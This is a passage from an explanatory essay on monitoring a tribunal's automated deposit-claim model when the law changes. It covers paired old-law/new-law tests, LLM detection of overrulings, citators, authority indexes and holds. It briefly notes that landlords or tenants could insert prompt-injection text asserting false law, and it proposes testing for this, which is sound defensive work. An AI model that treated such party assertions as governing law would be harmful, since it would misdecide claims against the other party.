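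That is encouraging, but the main results give only one score per model for the task. On the deposit docket, a model that ignored the ruling would give the same answers as one that applied it on the 800 claims the ruling does not affect, so it would pass 80% of a test drawn at random from the docket. A score in the seventies means little unless the cases whose outcome should change are scored separately from the rest.

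### Changes that the text does not show

Suppose judges begin to read "good faith" more narrowly, one decision at a time, until landlords who were merely forgetful no longer qualify. The statute is the same and no single ruling announces the change. Every text the tribunal supplies stays the same while the rule moves. If T is the supplied text and L is the rule that courts actually apply, then

P_t(Y|X,T) = Σ_L P(Y|X,L) P_t(L|X,T)

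When one text is compatible with several rules, courts can move from one rule to another, and P_t(Y|X,T) then drifts even though T is fixed. Concept drift can therefore still occur with the text as an input, and the tribunal still needs outcomes to detect it. Adding recent judgments to the input would help only once there were enough of them to show the pattern.

Models may also fail to recognise a reinterpretation of the law when the change is described to them. In a third task, Jung and colleagues gave models a judgment and a description of a change and asked for its cause. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash was right 90% of the time when the legal text had changed, but only 45% when the Supreme Court had reinterpreted the same text. For GPT-5 the figures were 71% and 54%. These reinterpretations were formal reversals of precedent, which are much easier to spot than a gradual narrowing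 of what "good faith" means.

A model can also quote the new law correctly but still decide by the old one. It might state that a landlord who misses the deadline loses his deductions, then award this landlord the money because he acted in good faith, as the old law allowed. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer cited the ruling would miss the error.

Citations to sections are an even weaker check, because an amended section usually keeps its number, so a correct citation does not show which version the model applied. *NitiBench+* reports that when models read the superseding rule, the measure of correct citations fell by only 0.04 while the overall score fell by 0.45, and concludes that checking citations does not detect the problem. These figures support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because the first measure runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 10, so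 both fell by about 4% of their range.

### A paired test for the deposit docket

The tribunal can check the verdict itself by changing the law and nothing else.

1. Lawyers choose a set of old claim files. In half of them the ruling should reverse the outcome, and in the other half it should make no difference.
2. For each file, they write down the correct outcome under the old law and under the new law, before anyone runs the model.
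3. The model decides each file twice, once with each version. The facts, the instructions and the settings are the same.
4. A file counts as a pass only if both outcomes are correct. The tribunal reports the two halves separately.

Requiring both outcomes to be correct prevents a model from passing by memory alone. A model that had learned the new rule in training might find for the tenant under either text, and a test with only the new text would not reveal that it had ignored the text. An invented rule is a stronger check because no model can have memorized it. The lawyers could, for example, write a version in which a landlord who is more than nine days late loses half of his deductions.

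*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses a similar two-sided design for changes to the facts, only some of which should alter the statutes a model applies. It also includes prompt injection, which is text put into the input to manipulate the model. This is relevant to a tribunal because landlords and tenants write part of the input. If a landlord's statement asserts that late lists are still excusable, the model should treat that as an argument, not as the governing law. The paired test could include files with such assertions.

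Two controls help to interpret the results. LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so the tribunal should run some files twice with the same law and count how often the outcome changes. It should also run some files with the rule reworded but its meaning unchanged, which should not affect the outcome.

Suppose there are 50 files in each half. The model switches its decision to the tenant in 30 of the 50 late-list files and changes its answer in 2 of the 50 that the ruling should not affect. If it did the same across the whole docket, it would award tenants 120 of the 200 late-list claims each month. About 84 of those 200 decisions would be wrong, compared with 180 for a model that never applied the ruling and 20 for one that always did.

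The 2 unwanted changes amount to a rate of 4%, which would mean 32 changed answers a month among the other 800 claims. Most of the model's earlier answers on those claims were right, so monthly errors among the 800 would rise from 80 to about 106. The total error rate would be 19%, well above the 10% before the ruling.

If the model passed all 50 late-list files, its failure rate on similar claims could still be as high as 6%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That limit holds only if the files resemble incoming claims. If every file states plainly that the list was late, the test will not show whether the model can work that out from two dates in an email.

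The tribunal could run the paired test on the day of the ruling, because the test requires no court decisions under the new law, only lawyers who can say what the right outcome is. That is easy when the rule is a fixed deadline. If the higher court had held that late landlords lose only "in serious cases", the lawyers might disagree about many of the files, and the tribunal could use only those on which they agreed. The test would then leave out the hardest claims, and the tribunal would still need audited outcomes to find out how well the model handles them.

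## Warnings from statutes and citations, and which cases to hold

A tribunal can give a model the new law, or test whether the model applies it, only once someone knows that the law has changed. Legislatures and courts usually publish their changes, so a tribunal that follows the right texts can learn of a new rule before the model decides any claims under it. Some texts state a change much more plainly than others, and the tribunal must also work out which claims each change affects.

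### Amendments with a commencement date

An amendment is the most direct warning, because the legislature publishes the new wording and the date it takes effect, often months ahead. If a new version of the deposit statute will govern tenancies signed from 1 January, the tribunal can prepare for it in the autumn. Software can check for amendments every night if someone keeps an accurate record of which text replaced which.

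Such records are seldom complete. Official texts that merge a statute with its amendments tend to be out of date, and LLMs cannot reliably do the merging instead. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which LLMs merged a single amendment exactly right 50% of the time and a chain of amendments 21% of the time.

Shah and colleagues tested how an incomplete record affects an LLM that checks citations. They used technical standards for the internet instead of statutes because the publisher records which standard replaced which. They gave the models an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new versions. For 24 of the 48 replacements, they deleted the link between the two versions, so the record wrongly showed the old standard as still in force.

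| Model | Caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the record than without it. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost detections for all except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer standard had updated without replacing.

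Running the two checks separately would be simpler. A lookup in the record catches the 24 replacements whose links survived, and Gemini catches 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone, for a total of 47 out of 48. Gemini given the incomplete record would catch only about 25. False alarms may be a bigger problem with statutes, though, because an amendment often changes one section and leaves the rest in force.

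### Express overruling

When a higher court expressly overrules a precedent, its opinion names the old case and explains the new rule. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether LLMs can extract this from the full text. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier one. The median opinion ran to about 17,600 words. The models had three tasks:

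1. Name the case or cases that the opinion overruled.
2. Answer whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always "true".
3. Answer whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The correct answer was always "false".

In the last two tasks the models could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed question |
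|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on shallow logic, such as the order of the dates, than on legal understanding. That may be right, but a model that answered "false" to every question would also score 100% on the reversed question.

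The wrong answers to the second task are more useful for designing a monitor. GPT-5 answered "false" for 55 of the 236 overrulings and "unknown" for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" for only 5 and "unknown" for 131. If a lawyer had read every opinion for which the answer was "unknown", Gemini would have missed 2% of the overrulings and GPT-5 23%. But every opinion in the study overruled a case, so the study does not show how many opinions without an overruling the lawyer would also have had to read.

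GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 35% of the decisions from 1810 to 1881 and 82% of those since 1954. A tribunal would mostly read new decisions, so the higher figure is more relevant, and models have improved since 2025. But even with a recent decision, a model can miss one of several overruled cases. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, and one model named only one of them. A tribunal that relied on that answer would keep applying the other.

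Some organisations rely on people to notice overturned cases. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built for New Jersey's public defenders. The researchers left general case law out of the tool, partly because they consider the automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved problem. The tool instead searches the office's own briefs, along with internal documents and public directives that contain alerts about overturned cases. A tribunal that deals only with deposits could probably have a lawyer read every relevant higher-court decision.

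### A new test

A higher court can also change the rule without naming every precedent it displaces. *Bruen* undermined many earlier decisions of the courts of appeals at once, and *Alice* changed patent practice without an amendment to the statute. A monitor that searched only for the word "overruled" could miss such decisions. A safer monitor would flag every higher-court decision that interprets a provision the tribunal applies, and a lawyer would then judge whether the test has changed.

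### When an overruling takes effect

Even an opinion that rejects a precedent does not always remove it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, define when a later decision overrules an earlier one in a common-law system. The earlier case must be relevant to the later one, and the two must have opposite outcomes. The later court must also have the power to overrule, which it has if

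- it ranks above the earlier court, or
- it is the same court and does not have to follow its own past decisions.

In their simplified version of the English courts, the Supreme Court can overrule itself. The Court of Appeal and the High Court can overrule only the courts below them, and county court decisions do not bind any court.

A decision is *per incuriam* if it goes against a binding precedent that the court had no power to overrule, and other courts of the same rank need not follow it. Suppose the Court of Appeal rules against a landlord who sent a late list in good faith, although it had excused such lateness in an earlier case. The new decision appears to be *per incuriam*, but its status depends on whether the Supreme Court had already overruled the earlier case. If it had, the Court of Appeal was free to depart from that case, and the new decision is sound. If the Supreme Court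 overruled the earlier case a month after the new decision, the Court of Appeal was still bound when it decided.

An overruled precedent can also come back. Suppose the High Court has excused late lists, and a later Court of Appeal decision appears to overrule it. If that later decision overlooked a binding Supreme Court judgment, it was *per incuriam*, and the High Court's precedent is reinstated. Di Florio and colleagues assume that lower courts must follow even the mistaken decisions of higher ones, so a tribunal at the bottom of the hierarchy would still have to apply the Court of Appeal's decision until a court with enough authority corrected it.

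A database that stores "overruled" as a permanent label can't represent any of this. It needs to store the court, the date and the cases behind each label, so that it can recalculate the label when one of those cases changes status. The logic also requires someone to specify which cases are relevant to one another. Di Florio and colleagues deliberately leave that open, and deciding it may be the hardest part in practice.

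### Commercial citators

Lawyers usually use a citator, a service that records how later cases have treated earlier ones, to check whether a precedent is still good law. Editors or software label each treatment, for example as "distinguished by", "criticized by" or "overruled by". The best-known American citators are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw, and BCite from Bloomberg Law.

Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared the three citators in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which advertises a rival product, he started with 73 decisions that a federal appeals court published in January 1984. He then read 357 later treatments of those decisions, each of which at least one citator had labelled negative. Only 53 had negative labels from all three, and in 40 the labels agreed on the type of negative treatment.

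Hellyer also judged which labels were right. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives his overall failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. Some errors were serious. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2019, notes that the US Supreme Court had later overruled four of the cases in the data. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four, and one mislabelled three. Such errors could also spread to the entries for other cases.

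These rates do not directly measure the share of changes that a tribunal would miss. They include negative treatments that a citator flagged but described wrongly, which a lawyer who read every flag would still find. But the sample contains no treatments that all three citators missed. The products may also have changed since 2018.

Most later checks come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Filevine's product manager looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, and found 28 negative treatments on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That overlap is consistent with 12 shared treatments, which would mean Lexis had only one that Westlaw lacked. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Comparison Study* (2026) compared 1,000 cases and reports that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed or overruled cases at nearly identical rates. Similar rates do not show that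 the two services flag the same cases, or that either flags them correctly.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether LLMs could do the editors' work, using 239 of the treatments Hellyer annotated. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 79.1% of them correctly into five broad categories, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. Gemini found 21 of the 30 treatments that invalidated a precedent. With finer labels, GPT-5-mini found 2 of the 6 in which the later case itself overruled the earlier one.

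The legal research company Paxton claims much better results for its AI citator, with 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples, according to LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). The examples came from CaseHOLD, where, according to Demir and Canbaz, the task is to determine from a single sentence whether a case was overruled. That is much easier than finding the overruling in a long opinion.

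Citators can also be slow to reveal a change. Eighteen of the treatments that Demir and Canbaz used were later cases recognising that another decision had overruled the precedent. A tribunal that missed the overruling and noticed only the later recognition would have applied the old rule in the meantime.

### Splits and citation patterns

A split arises when courts of equal rank read the same rule differently, as American appeals courts have done with the gun ban for people with felony convictions. The split does not change the law in either court's territory, but it makes a higher court ruling more likely. Software can detect splits, but it raises many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 12 of the 16 treatments that noted a conflict between authorities, but only about a third of its conflict flags were correct.

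Changes in what courts cite are an even less direct signal. *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007) found shifts in the US Supreme Court's citations that matched broad eras of legal thought. Matsumoto, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Hypergraph Change Point Detection using Adapted Cardinality-Based Gadgets*, tried to date shifts more exactly, using American court opinions from 1939 to 2024. They treated all the authorities cited in one judgment as a linked group, summarised each year's groups as a list of numbers, and compared each list with those from preceding years.

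The largest changes came in 1965, 1967, 1988 and 2020. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the 1988 change to a 1984 ruling on the right to a fair trial and two 1986 rulings on when a civil case can end without a trial. If they are right, the signal came two to four years after the law changed. A tribunal that waited that long for a signal would decide 4,800 to 9,600 late-list claims under the old rule.

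The attributions are uncertain, because the researchers looked for explanations after they had the dates. They connect 1965 and 1967 with *Miranda v. Arizona*, but the Supreme Court decided that case in 1966, so it can't have changed citations in 1965. The method also picks the top 5% of years, however small the changes. It did not pick 2022, the year of *Dobbs* and *Bruen*.

In *When Common Law Ages*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how far each of four million American decisions broke from established citation pathways, and found that such breaks became rarer between 1800 and 2000. A threshold based on older decisions could therefore be too high to detect an important break today.

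### Implied overruling and gradual narrowing

A court can contradict a precedent without mentioning it. Di Florio and colleagues' definition of overruling can still cover this, since it requires an opposite outcome on relevant facts but no announcement from the court. But a citator built on citations can't detect the contradiction, because no citation connects the two cases.

Filevine's citator also searches for opinions with similar reasoning and uses LLMs to identify conflicts. The company gives the example of a 1985 decision and a 2005 decision that contradict each other without either citing the other. The approach is sensible, but the evaluation that Legal Tech Monitor describes covers a separate tool for checking briefs, not the citator. Demir and Canbaz's data contain only one recognised implied overruling, too few to measure how well LLMs find them.

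Gradual narrowing is even harder to detect because there may be no single decision that changes the rule. Courts might leave the precedent on good faith standing but distinguish it in one case because the landlord had an agent and in another because the landlord had ignored a reminder, until almost nobody qualifies. LLMs are fairly good at spotting such decisions one at a time, and GPT-5-mini recognised 104 of the 126 treatments that distinguished a precedent. But more than half of the treatments in Demir and Canbaz's data were of this kind, so a single one is weak evidence that the rule is narrowing. Signs of reluctance or doubt would be stronger evidence, but the model was much worse at recognising them. It recognised 2 of the 8 cases that declined to extend a precedent, 4 of the 36 that criticised one, and none of the 9 that questioned one. Merging similar labels helped, and Gemini 2.5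 Flash found 27 of the 49 treatments in the combined category of criticism and doubt.

Suppose courts cite the precedent on good faith 40 times a year, and the number of citing cases that distinguish it rises from 4 to 8 to 14 over three years. The increase would justify auditing more late-list claims, but it would not show that the rule had changed, because landlords might be relying on the precedent in weaker cases.

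### The authority index

To act on a warning, the tribunal needs to know which automated decisions depend on the law in question. An authority index lists, for each fact pattern the system handles, the statutes and precedents that determine the answer. Part of the index for the deposit docket might look like this:

| Fact pattern | Claims a month | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Late list, sent in good faith | 200 | Statutory deadline; precedent that excuses lateness in good faith |
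| List on time, damage disputed | 500 | Statutory rule on deductions; precedent on wear and tear |

When the higher court overrules the precedent on good faith, a search of the index finds the 200 late-list claims. The OOD detector would divert none of them, but the tribunal can then impose a hold, a temporary order that sends every such claim to a judge, even if its facts are familiar.

The index has to be specific. If it listed only "the deposit statute" for every pattern, the warning would match all 1,000 claims, and if it listed the statutory deadline but left out the precedent, the warning would match none. The index should also refer to particular holdings, because a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact.

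A tribunal that supplies the legal texts to an LLM already has a partial list of authorities. A classifier trained on past outcomes provides no such list, so lawyers have to trace each fact pattern to its source. Software may help where a judgment follows a precedent without citing it. *LegalVis* (2022) infers which of Brazil's binding precedents a document relies on. One document contained the text of Binding Precedent 37 before that precedent existed, because it was quoting Precedent 339, which was later converted into the binding one. An index therefore also needs to include each authority's earlier names.

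The hold must also cover claims whose pattern is uncertain. If the landlord says the list was on time and the tenant says it was late, the new ruling may decide the case. A claim with no recorded date for the list belongs in the hold for the same reason.

### What a hold costs

Suppose a judge's decision costs £60 more than an automated one, and a wrong decision costs the parties and the tribunal £300. If judges get every held claim right, a hold on the 200 late-list claims has these effects in one month:

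| | The rule has changed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of judges | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Wrong decisions avoided | 180 | 20 |
| Value of avoiding them | £54,000 | £6,000 |
| Net effect | £42,000 gained | £6,000 lost |

The hold is worthwhile if the probability that the rule has changed is above 12.5%, which is one real change for every seven false alarms. If a wrong decision costs only £120, the threshold rises to 50%.

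An express overruling or an amendment that has taken effect easily passes the lower threshold, but an unread negative flag from a citator may not. Only 30 of Demir and Canbaz's 239 treatments, or 12.6%, invalidated the precedent, and some of those may have concerned a point irrelevant to the tribunal. A lawyer should therefore read the flagged opinion before any claims are held. If this takes a day, the model would decide about 7 late-list claims in the meantime, 6 of them wrongly if the rule had changed. Splits and shifts in citation patterns justify more audits but not, by themselves, a hold.

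A false alarm need not last a month, because the tribunal can soon tell from the judges' decisions on the held claims whether the rule has changed. If tenants win only 1 of the first 20, the late-list rule is almost certainly the same, and the tribunal can return the remaining claims to the model, with a net loss of about £600. It would take longer to rule out a vague new test.

The table leaves out delay. If judges can take on only 100 extra claims a month, the queue grows by 100 every month, and a claimant who joins it after three months waits three more months. A tribunal that plans to use holds needs spare judges, or at least an agreed order for postponing other work.

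### Ending a hold

A hold should end when an updated model has matched human decisions under the new rule, not after a fixed number of weeks. During the hold, the updated model can decide the same claims as the judges, without them seeing its answers. The old model was wrong in 10% of late-list claims before the ruling, so the tribunal might end the hold once it has good evidence that the updated model's error rate on these claims is below 15%.

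With 200 claims, a reasonable test is to allow at most 21 disagreements with the judges. A model with a true error rate of 15% would pass only about 4% of the time. A model as good as the old one, with an error rate of 10%, would pass about 65% of the time, so it might need a second month. A model that still followed the overruled precedent would disagree with the judges about 180 times.

The tribunal should count mistakes against each side separately. After the ruling, a model that awarded every late-list claim to the tenant would be wrong in 20 of 200 claims. It would usually pass, although every landlord who deserved to win would lose.

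If landlords settle most of these disputes and only 22 a month reach a decision, collecting 200 decisions takes nine months. The hold is a small burden in that case, and the tribunal could leave such claims to judges. A vague rule may also need a long hold. Suppose two judges decide some of the same claims separately and disagree in a quarter of them. If each errs independently and equally often, each is wrong about 15% of the time. Even a perfect model would disagree with a judge that often and usually fail the test.

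The tribunal should also keep the old model. The American labour board once restored its earlier joint-employer test two months after replacing it. A system on hold could then have gone back to the version that applied the earlier test, once judges had confirmed that this version still gave the right answers.
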